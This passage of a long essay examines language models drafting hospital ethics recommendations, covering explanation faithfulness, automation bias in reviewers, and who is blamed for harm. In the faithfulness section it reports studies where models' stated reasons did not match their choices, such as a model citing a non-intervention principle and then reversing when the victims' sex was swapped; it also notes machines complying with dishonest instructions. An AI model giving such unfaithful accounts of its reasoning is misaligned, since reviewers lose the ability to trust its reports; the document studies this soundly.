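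Lange's examples come largely from fields such as medical imaging, where people can measure accuracy. For ethics advice, the first situation is close to permanent. A developer can compare a model's verdicts with those of a panel of ethicists, but that measures only agreement, and the panel may be wrong. The last situation is common too, because a consultant who has talked to the patient, the family and the staff knows things that aren't in the chart. By Lange's rules, a committee should rarely defer to a model on a hard case. It can still learn from the draft if the members have reasons of their own to compare with it.

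### The objections to models as ethics advisers

Byrnes and Robinson raise two objections, mainly against programs that learn from cases ethicists have marked as permissible or problematic. One concerns transparency. Even if such a program displays the weight it gave to autonomy and to health, staff still don't know why autonomy should outweigh health in a given case. They compare this to saying that a football team won because it scored more points.

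A language model can write a fuller explanation in seconds. Byrnes and Robinson imagine a hospital using one to explain the other program's verdicts. They respond with the example of an obstetrician who recommends a caesarean because he wants to play golf, then searches online for respectable reasons to give the patient. The reasons he finds might be good, but they don't explain why he recommended the caesarean.

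The story fits a hospital where one program makes the decision and another explains it. But in the dialysis case, a single model wrote both the recommendation and the reasons, so whether the two were connected is an empirical question. Researchers have made some progress on answering it.

The other objection is about the program's authority over staff. If they may ignore the program, they will follow it only when they already agree, so it adds nothing. If they must follow it, nobody can stop its mistakes. A hospital could have an ethicist check every recommendation, but the ethicist would then have to review each case, and the hospital would lose the saving that made the program attractive.

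Advice that people are free to reject can still change their minds if it comes with good reasons, so the claim that optional advice adds nothing seems hasty. Byrnes and Robinson accept this for human ethicists, who can argue back and learn details of the case from the staff. Current language models can do some of this too, although Craig Klugman, in Kusterbeck's 2024 article, expects AI to be less likely than a human ethicist to challenge a clinician.

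The point about effort is harder to answer. A model can save a consultant hours of typing and literature searching at little risk. But if the consultant also uses it to skip reading the chart and thinking about the patient, nobody has done the work needed to answer for the recommendation.

Ferrario and Biller-Andorno (2024) argue in *Large language models in medical ethics* that models are useful in the field but are not experts in it. They explain why in *Curb your enthusiasm*, a dialogue between a technology enthusiast and a medical ethicist. The ethicist says that models produce answers by computing the probabilities of words, which is not understanding. Expertise also takes conscientiousness, curiosity, perseverance and humility, which the ethicist says we can't ascribe to a model. Ferrario and Biller-Andorno would use models to teach students and to search health records for relevant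 evidence. The dialysis case shows the risk of searching records this way. The model's moral reasoning may have been sensible given the summary, but the model failed in what it retrieved from the record.

Models have improved greatly since these two papers appeared in 2024 (Byrnes and Robinson first published theirs that December). In a pilot study in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, MBA students and ethics experts rated ethical advice from language models as highly as advice from a human expert. These ratings show that the advice reads well and probably that it is sensible, but they don't settle whether the model understands anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that successful answers in moral scenarios are not evidence of moral understanding. This dispute matters less for accountability than it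 might seem to, because people can learn ethics from a textbook, which understands nothing, and the person who signs the recommendation is the one who needs to understand it.

Human consultants are arguably opaque too, since people often reach a moral verdict quickly and find the reasons afterwards. It would be unfair to reject models for failing a standard that human ethicists also fail. But a human consultant has colleagues who can question them again next month and notice if their principles change from one patient to the next. The consultant also has a reputation and a job to lose, whereas a model can answer follow-up questions but has nothing to lose if the answers are bad.

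### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

Researchers call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. A common test of faithfulness is to add a hint to a question, see whether it changes the model's answer, and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, mentioned the hint in 1 to 20% of cases. It also cites a 2026 study of 12 open-weight models, whose faithfulness ranged from about 40% to 90%. It is unwise to quote a single rate for "AI" when results vary this much.

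Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, take a more practical approach. If an explanation is faithful, it should help an observer predict what the model will say about a similar case. They gave other models a question and the tested model's answer, and asked them to predict its answer to a slightly different question, with and without its explanation. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

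$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here *A* is the proportion of correct predictions. If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 78% with it, the gain is 0.08/0.30, or about 27%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations carried information about how the models decide. The models' own explanations were also more informative than those from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger models. This supports Byrnes and Robinson's suspicion of having one system explain another's verdict.

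But between 5% and 15% of explanations misled every predictor. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. A committee that read only the first answer would have seen a respectable principle, but not that the principle didn't govern the model's choices. Most test questions were predictions about things like heart disease and income, so the overall rates may not hold for ethics.

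In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge 500 short moral scenarios and select the principles behind their verdicts. Three leading models matched the majority human verdict 88 to 89% of the time, but often for different reasons. On everyday moral questions, the overlap between a person's principles and a model's averaged 0.35, measured as the number of principles both selected divided by the number either selected.

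By comparison, the average between two people was only 0.42. The leading models averaged 0.69 with each other, which should concern a committee more, because a hospital that asks a second model for a second opinion is likely to get something closer to the first opinion than another person would give.

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, come closest to questioning a model as one might question a committee. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas, none of them clinical. A judging model identified the type of argument in each response, such as an argument from consequences, and asked the standard critical questions for that type. Two judging models then scored the defence. About 18% of the defences failed on at least one criterion. GPT-5.4 failed 1% of the time, while Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed about half the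 time. Under questioning, models seldom contradicted themselves and more often hedged until little of the original claim was left.

Henselmans and colleagues also compared the reasoning before the verdict with the justification after it for the eight models whose reasoning was available in some form. For every model, the type of argument differed in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Arguments from consequences were more common in the justifications (16%) than in the reasoning (8%). A single model classified all the arguments, so some of the mismatch may be noise. Still, a committee that reads only the justification may think the model's reasoning was about consequences when it was more about values or rules.

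Lofty language doesn't help a person judge a model's draft. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development to classify more than 600 answers from 13 models. The top two stages, which appeal to abstract principles, accounted for 86% of the answers, compared with roughly 20% among human adults. Some mid-sized models appealed to such principles to justify choices that fitted a lower stage. Kohlberg's scale is crude, but the result is a good reason not to trust a draft more because it mentions human dignity.

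### Whether faithfulness matters if members check the reasons

Even if the reasons in a draft had nothing to do with how the model reached its recommendation, the members could check each one against the chart, look for objections and conclude that the argument holds. They would then have their own justification, and its origin wouldn't matter much. Similarly, if a second obstetrician examined the golfer's patient and found that one of the reasons from the internet applied, that doctor could recommend a caesarean with a clear conscience.

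*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) recommends, roughly, that people treat a model's explanations as arguments to evaluate and not as accounts of how it reasoned. Yet it also warns that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. These positions are hard to reconcile unless the safety of acting on an explanation depends heavily on how thoroughly people evaluate it.

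Ethics cases are hard when both sides have decent arguments. A capable model can write a good argument for either side, so members who find a draft convincing have learned only that a good argument exists. They need to see the best argument for the other side before they can say which is stronger. They could ask the model to write it, or better, ask a colleague who disagrees.

An unfaithful explanation can also hide the factor that decided the recommendation. Suppose the dialysis patient's lack of family made the model more likely to recommend stopping, but the draft discusses only the burden of treatment. Members who check the argument about burden may find nothing wrong with it. They could detect the hidden factor by adding a devoted daughter to the case, changing nothing else, and asking again, much as Mayne and colleagues did with their trolley dilemma. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues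 that designers should make this sort of scrutiny easier by building medical AI that lets practitioners understand how it arrives at a recommendation and decide whether to change their own view.

Faithfulness therefore matters least to the members who check most carefully. The next section covers how often people check at all.

### A test for the person who signs

Before anyone signs, a hospital can check whether that person could defend the recommendation under questioning without citing the model. It can base its questions on Hills's list of abilities. The signatory should be able to explain the recommendation in their own words, say why it is better than the strongest alternative, and say what they would recommend if an important fact were different. The last question is the hardest to bluff, because someone who has memorised the draft won't find the answer in it.

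The nurses in the HIV case would pass. If asked about a patient who needed only one dose, they could explain why forcing treatment might then be right.

The chair in the dialysis case might start well by saying that treatment had become a heavy burden for someone so ill. If asked what the patient wanted, the chair would say that the patient had expressed no preference. If then asked how they knew that, the chair would have to cite the summary, and therefore the model. If a colleague had asked that question before the vote, the committee would have had a reason to open the chart.

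The test shouldn't stop people from relying on others for facts. The chair can cite a kidney specialist on the patient's prognosis, since the family can question the specialist. For the patient's wishes, the chair should be able to cite the chart or someone who spoke to the patient. A model can find the relevant page, as long as someone reads it and looks for contrary evidence.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a recommendation is right, because thoughtful people can defend bad decisions sincerely and well. The test is also easier for articulate people. An experienced nurse may correctly sense that something is wrong before being able to say what, so nobody should have to pass the test to object. A hospital committee with only a few cases a year has time for the test, but a research board with hundreds of applications might have to reserve it for the riskiest studies.

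A hospital should apply the same test when no model was involved. A chair who can only repeat what a human consultant said also fails it, although the family can then at least ask the consultant.

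## Why reviewers approve what a model drafts

Checking a model's draft properly takes nearly as much thought as writing one, but the committee in the dialysis case spent twelve minutes on the model's draft and approved it without opening the patient's chart.

That is rubber-stamping, which means formally approving a machine's analysis without judging it independently. Diligent reviewers acting in good faith can do it too, because they are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it themselves. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* separates errors of commission, where a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, from errors of omission, where a clinician fails to act because the system did not prompt them. The dialysis committee's error was mostly one of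 omission.

### The draft comes first

People who start from a suggested answer tend to stay too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. A committee member who reads a model's draft before thinking about the case never finds out what they would have concluded without it. Researchers can measure the influence of advice by giving different people opposite advice about the same dilemma.

In the first experiment of *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), 189 British adults considered everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 or to a stranger for $300. GPT-4o had written advice for each side, and the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a PhD. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the advice influenced them about equally whichever source was named.

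In the second experiment, 490 people first tried a chatbot on other problems. For half of them, the researchers had set it to give useless answers. For example, it told one participant who asked about idle teammates that daily interpretive dance might help. These people rated the chatbot badly, but its next piece of moral advice still influenced them about as much as it influenced people who had used a good one.

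Distrust of AI seems to offer little protection against its influence. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human moral advisors more than AI but still tended to shift their judgements towards the AI's advice. The distrust also fades. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, people preferred the AI's advice for 27% of dilemmas at first and for 47% once they had seen how good it was.

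Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023) asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got contradictory answers. They then showed each participant one of the answers and one of two versions of the trolley problem. Among the 767 people who could later identify both the advice and its source, the advice shifted opinion in both versions. It reversed the majority view on whether to push a stranger off a bridge to stop the trolley. Yet 80% said they would have made the same judgement without it, which suggests that some didn't notice the influence and so couldn't correct for it.

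The bridge result did not replicate in Japan. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) repeated the experiment there as part of a study of 1,814 people. Advice again changed opinions about switching the trolley to another track, but had no detectable effect on opinions about pushing the stranger. Ikeda suggests that judgements based on strong negative emotions are harder to change. If so, a nurse who has cared for a patient for weeks may resist a bad draft better than a committee member who has only read about the patient, though no experiment has tested this.

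Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built one chatbot that argued from moral rules and another that argued from consequences. They had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with one or the other. Right afterwards, the two groups differed by about 0.9 standard deviations in their inclination towards rules and almost 1 in their inclination towards consequences. Two weeks later, with no further contact with the chatbots, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

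In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could shift the moral judgements of 53 people in Hong Kong. Participants rated how immoral they found acts such as promoting an incompetent relative, on a scale from 1 to 9. The chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was high and for severity if it was low. Average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1 when it argued for leniency and rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when it argued for severity, and the changes were still there two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, so they probably hadn't noticed that it was steering them. Teng and colleagues report that their checks ruled out the usual tendency of extreme ratings to drift towards the middle as an explanation. However, the sample is small, and the chatbot had little consistent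 effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts.

Researchers gave these chatbots a deliberate slant, whereas a hospital's model would probably have a milder one, like the preference for principlism that Rahimzadeh found in ChatGPT. But every consultant in the hospital may use the same model for years. The participants were also members of the public who decided alone and had nothing at stake. Committee members have experience and can argue with each other, which ought to help unless they have all read the same draft first.

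### Clinicians with good and bad advice

Diagnostic questions have right answers, so researchers can measure whether advice helps, and it often does. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with citations and could revise their answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

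That is a net gain overall, but the average depends on how often the model is right. When a physician had the right answer and the model had the wrong one, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases and would have done better without help in the other 17.

A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 tested whether training keeps physicians from accepting a model's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that all 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI and that none had to consult the model. Both conditions favoured the physicians. About 70% consulted the model anyway, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into the model's suggestions on three of six cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% on average, against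 84.9% for the group with sound suggestions, according to the newsletter AI-Rx.

Experience helps more than the course seems to have, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A real product that was wrong 30% of the time would soon lose its users, so these figures are better evidence of how strongly wrong suggestions can sway readers than of how often they cause harm in practice.

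AI advice had less influence in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they moved their first estimate across an important 25% threshold to follow the advice only 67 times. Of those changes, 38 were for the worse and 29 for the better. Time pressure did not make harmful changes more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

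In some trials, access to a language model has had little effect. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a model. Those with it scored 76% and those without it 74%, although the model alone did much better than the unaided group. The physicians who had the model apparently ignored much of its good advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews later trials with better results, including one from 2026 in which diagnosis improved whether the model gave the first opinion or the second. Reviewers can therefore rely on a model too little as well as too much, and a hospital that only warns its staff against trusting the model may make underreliance worse.

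Evidence from real clinics is also mixed. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), researchers at a large public hospital in China randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot before their appointments, in a trial of more than 10,000 visits. The chatbot tended to steer patients away from medication and towards tests, and the decisions patients and physicians reached shifted the same way. By contrast, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. This suggests that physicians didn't copy the chatbot wholesale, but it doesn't show what they would do with a wrong suggestion.

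None of these trials concerned ethics advice. A draft could plausibly influence reviewers more there, because ethics committees seldom learn whether they were right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify.

### Reasons that look like checking

Reasons in a draft seem to invite scrutiny, since a reader can disagree with a reason more easily than with a bare verdict. Landes and colleagues tested whether readers do scrutinize them. In their third experiment, 663 people received a recommendation to take the selfish option in a dilemma. One group also got sensible reasons, and another got absurd ones, such as the risk that an underpriced laptop might feel unappreciated. A third group got no reasons, only a neutral restatement of the dilemma to make up the length.

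The sensible reasons persuaded people no more than the restatement did. The absurd ones moved people about seven points away from the advice on a 100-point scale. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and then defer to it. Readers checked the reasons mainly for signs that something was wrong. A fluent draft from a current model rarely contains such signs, even when it leaves out something important.

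The sensible reasons for wanting an extra $100 may have told people nothing new, whereas the reasons in a hospital case might include facts or considerations that committee members hadn't thought of. But Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found the same pattern in a life-and-death dilemma. Their experiment had 1,269 participants, according to its published version, *Justification optional*. People followed advice without an argument as readily as advice with one, and this was equally true when they thought a human had given it. Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice offers an easy escape from a dilemma. That explanation fits ethics committees uncomfortably well, because they often receive cases that other people wanted to escape.

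Citations have more influence than arguments, and the influence is not always good. Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians whether the cited sources supported the model's answer. Among physicians who had the right answer when the model was wrong, 23 of the 25 who saw no support in the citations kept their answer, compared with only 8 of the 23 who thought a citation supported the model. The numbers are small, and physicians already inclined to believe the model may have read its citations more generously. Still, the same could happen with ethics literature, where a real article on the burdens of dialysis could seem to support stopping it for a patient who wanted to continue.

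Explanations failed as a safeguard in a 2023 vignette experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also reviews. In the experiment, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed acute breathing problems with help from an AI tool that the researchers had deliberately biased for some cases. The biased advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73%. When the tool also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its prediction, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two figures could have been due to chance. The tool classified images and its explanations were highlighted images, so the result applies only loosely to a draft written by a language model.

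### What nobody thinks to look for

In all these experiments, the material contained an error that people could in principle have noticed, whereas an omission, like the missing note in the dialysis case, leaves nothing on the page to question.

AHRQ, a US federal agency for research on health care quality, describes several tendencies that make this worse. With functional fixedness, a person who has seen one plausible solution struggles to think of others. With automation complacency, people monitor a system less closely because it seldom fails. The agency also describes the generation effect, in which people remember what they produce better than what they read. A consultant who used to write summaries by hand would have remembered odd details from the chart and might have mentioned one in the meeting, but one who reads a model's summary has fewer of these details to remember.

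A draft can leave out moral considerations as well as facts. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared the reasons that people and language models gave for their verdicts on 1,618 personal dilemmas from an online forum. The ten values that models mentioned most often made up 81.6% of their value mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the people's. Models matched human opinion best when people largely agreed and worst when opinion was evenly divided.

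Forum users are not ethicists, and a crowd will naturally mention more things than one adviser. But the finding suggests that committees should be careful with hard cases. These reach a committee because people disagree about them, which is when a model's draft is most likely to leave out what one side cares about. A member who reads three good paragraphs on autonomy may not notice that the draft omits the patient's obligations to a child.

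A model can also find what people have missed. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026) gave the records of 17 cancer patients to two small language models running on a hospital laptop. The tumour board, a group of specialists who agree on treatment, discussed and decided each case before seeing the models' recommendations. In one case, a model flagged an unexplained finding on a scan that nobody had followed up, and the board changed its recommendation.

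The ethics committee that approved the study required the board to decide before seeing the models' advice. The board could then change its decision only where a model raised something it had overlooked or misjudged. Under these rules, members marked the advice as potentially hazardous in 27% of their ratings for one model and 17% for the other. Buhr and colleagues had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so the study can't show how much deciding first helped members reject it.

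Writing down its first view probably doesn't fully protect a committee from being swayed by a model's draft. In a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff had people make moral decisions and then gave them advice from an AI or a human. People became much less likely to stick to their choice when the advice opposed it. But a committee with a written first view can at least see that it changed its mind and ask what new fact or argument was responsible. If there wasn't one, it should be suspicious of the change.

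### The price of disagreeing

Even a reviewer who suspects a problem with a draft has reasons to approve it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of a specialist who examines a patient's thyroid lump and thinks it is a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. The specialist can agree with the tool and order a biopsy. To disagree, they must document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing the biopsy. If the tool turns out to be right, they may also be liable for the delay.

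The risk of a lawsuit is probably smaller for a committee member who rejects a draft on ethical grounds. But a member who agrees doesn't have to say anything, whereas one who objects has to speak up in front of colleagues, give a reason and perhaps keep everyone waiting while someone searches the chart.

Checking looks even less worthwhile once the time it takes is counted. Suppose a consultant receives 100 drafts a year, three of which have a serious flaw, and needs two hours to check each one against the chart. Checking them all takes 200 hours, or about 67 hours for every flaw found. If a better model reduces the flawed drafts to one in 100, the consultant spends all 200 hours finding one flaw. Patients are safer, but to the consultant each hour of checking is only a third as rewarding. This is one reason to expect reviewers to become more complacent as models improve.

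The health insurer Cigna is an extreme example. In 2023, ProPublica reported that the company's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna covered for it and flagged mismatches. Doctors could then reject the flagged claims in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna disputed the account, saying that the system sped up payment for routine procedures and that nobody was refused care because the review took place after treatment.

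Unlike a language model, the software applied fixed rules and wrote no persuasive reasons, so the case shows that people can rubber-stamp decisions even without fluent text to mislead them. An insurer also saves money when its doctors reject claims, while an ethics committee has no such direct interest in a particular answer. The similarity is in how the work was designed. Doctors could agree with the software on a whole batch of claims in one click, but had to open a file to disagree. The dialysis committee didn't open the file either, though it spent 600 times as long on its patient as Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on a claim.

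### Feeling less responsible

Some reviewers notice a problem, have time to raise it and still do nothing, because the decision doesn't feel like theirs. Psychologists have studied this in groups since the 1960s. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard over an intercom what sounded like someone having a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85% of those who thought they were the only listener went for help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

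This diffusion of responsibility is less general than textbooks once suggested. Richard Philpot and colleagues found that in security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries, at least one bystander stepped in about nine times out of ten, and that help was more likely when more people were present. But committee members reading a tidy draft can't see that something is wrong the way bystanders to a street fight can, so their situation is probably closer to the one in Darley and Latané's intercom experiment.

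An experiment that the economists Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech published in 2020 comes closer to a vote. Some participants decided alone whether to accept money in return for the death of a laboratory mouse. Others decided in groups of eight, and if even one member took the money, eight mice died. More people agreed to the killing in the groups, largely because they expected someone else to agree and thought their own refusal would make no difference. This is the excuse "it would have passed without me", made before the decision instead of after it. One approval can't settle a majority vote, but a member who expects a unanimous result has the same reason to think their vote doesn't matter.

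People may also try less hard when they work with a machine. In 2023, Dietlind Cymek and colleagues had 42 people search images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and half received boards that a robot had already inspected. The robot missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of these, and people working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups searched for a similar amount of time and thought they were trying hard. A hospital that records how long ethics committee members spend on a draft would therefore not detect the difference.

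Delegating to a machine can also make people more willing to do wrong. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the dice rolls they reported, so lying earned more. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they instead gave a machine a general goal, ranging from accuracy to profit, only 12 to 16% asked for full honesty. People cheated less when they had to specify what the machine should report for each roll, apparently because they found it harder to ask for a lie explicitly.

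A consultant could do something similar without intending to cheat. If they ask a model for a recommendation that the treating team will find acceptable, they make it more likely that the model will leave out the patient's objection, even though they didn't ask it to. The comparison is limited because the participants in the *Nature* experiments stood to gain money and gave instructions instead of reviewing a draft. When they gave their instructions in ordinary language, they did not consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people to, but the machines were much more likely to comply.

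In *AI-Powered Moral Advisors*, a presentation of their earlier experiments, Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel (2023) report that users take advantage of a machine's mistakes instead of correcting them, and they call the human in the loop "a placebo rather than a panacea". A committee might do the same if a draft recommended what everyone found convenient, such as ending a long and expensive stay in intensive care. Members who would never have proposed this themselves could find it easy to approve.

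### Why a low override rate proves nothing

A hospital that wants to know whether its reviewers are rubber-stamping might count how often they override the model. A rate near zero looks suspicious, and a modest one looks like evidence of independent judgement. Neither impression is reliable, because the rate mixes up the quality of the drafts with the quality of the review. If *f* is the share of drafts that are flawed, *c* is the share of flawed drafts that the reviewer catches, and *u* is the share of sound drafts that the reviewer overrides unnecessarily, then

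$$\text{override rate} = f \times c + (1 - f) \times u$$

The hospital observes only the number on the left. Many combinations of the three numbers on the right would produce it.

Two hypothetical reviewers each see 200 drafts and never override a sound one. The first uses a model that produces flawed drafts 3% of the time, and catches every flawed draft. The second uses a model that produces flawed drafts 12% of the time, and catches a quarter of them. Both reviewers override six drafts, but the second also approves 18 flawed ones.

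| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed drafts among 200 | 6 | 24 |
| Share caught | 100% | 25% |
| Overrides | 6 | 6 |
| Flawed drafts approved | 0 | 18 |

Both reviewers have an override rate of 3%. A manager who looked only at that figure would think they were equally careful, even though the second had let 18 flawed recommendations through.

Published figures can mislead in the same way. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which 12 of 5,264 readings by pathologists (0.2%) met a strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of the readings, so the pathologists adopted its error in 10% of the cases where they could have. If the AI had been wrong more often, equally careful pathologists would have made more of these mistakes.

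The hospital could tell the two invented reviewers apart by giving them drafts with known flaws. If it planted 20 flawed drafts among the real ones, the first reviewer would catch about 20 and the second about 5. Chance would be unlikely to hide a difference that large, since a reviewer who catches a quarter of flaws on average would catch between 2 and 8 of the 20 more than nine times out of ten. Twenty drafts would not reliably separate a reviewer who catches 90% of flaws from one who catches 70%, because their expected scores are 18 and 14 and chance could easily close that gap.

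Airports already test their staff this way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. But people miss fewer targets when targets are common. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A hospital that plants many flawed drafts in a short time will therefore probably overestimate how well its reviewers do on an ordinary day. It should spread the planted drafts out, and it must make sure someone withdraws each one before it reaches a patient's chart.

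The planted flaws must also be ones that everybody would accept as flaws. Leaving a patient's clear refusal out of a summary meets this standard, but giving too little weight to a family's religious views may not, because two good ethicists could disagree about the right weight. Planted drafts can therefore measure whether reviewers check facts and notice missing considerations, but they are much less useful for measuring the quality of reviewers' moral judgement.

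An office like the one at Arlington, with about 700 research applications a year, could hide 20 planted drafts among the real ones. A clinical ethics committee with three consultations a year would have to use a practice session instead, and its members would be more alert than usual because they would know it was a test. The session would still be useful if it showed that the committee approved a draft without asking to see the chart.

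## Who is blamed when a recommendation does harm

Suppose a nurse finds the missing note a month after the dialysis patient's death, and the hospital learns that the patient wanted treatment to continue. Staff, managers and perhaps reporters will want to know whose fault it was. They may not blame the person who had the most control, or the one who could most easily have prevented the death.

### The moral crumple zone

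*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the moral and legal blame despite having had limited control over what happened. The term refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, but in Elish's account the technology is protected at the operator's expense.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. Then a relief valve stuck open and water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles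 Times* headline blamed the accident mainly on human error.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with it. They had also told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves, and the designers had left the operators to guess the water level.

Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot, which needs their readings, disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the readings and stopped the stall warning. The warning started again whenever a pilot began to lower the nose. All 228 people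 died, less than five minutes after the sensors froze. French investigators listed equipment, training and communication among the causes, but American news outlets concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane.

Elish traces the pattern partly to how regulators define failure. They count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can have failed. A hospital could produce the same effect with a policy that the model only drafts recommendations and a professional always decides, because every bad recommendation would then count as the professional's failure.

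Courts can move blame back to the organisations. In May 2026, a Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and called them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). A lower court had acquitted both in 2023. The appeal court's presiding judge said that the lower court had ignored the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000, and both planned to appeal, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). The victims' families had fought for the verdict for almost 17 years, but the dialysis patient has no family to pursue a case.

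*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies Elish's idea to current AI and warns that keeping a "human in the loop" can shift liability to users while providers disclaim the harm. Its example is a test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 while Uber's software was driving. The software failed to recognise her, but prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Elish notes that the car's own emergency braking would probably have stopped the car in time, but it was off whenever Uber's software was driving.

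Not every failure produces a crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents because of a software error. Its display indicated that no dose had been delivered. Patients sued the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests that the technicians escaped blame partly because only patients' pain could have alerted them to the fault. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had traced the cause.

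Elish chose these accidents to illustrate a concept and analysed how people explained them afterwards. The accidents show that the nearest human can absorb the blame, but not how often this happens.

### Clinicians as liability sinks

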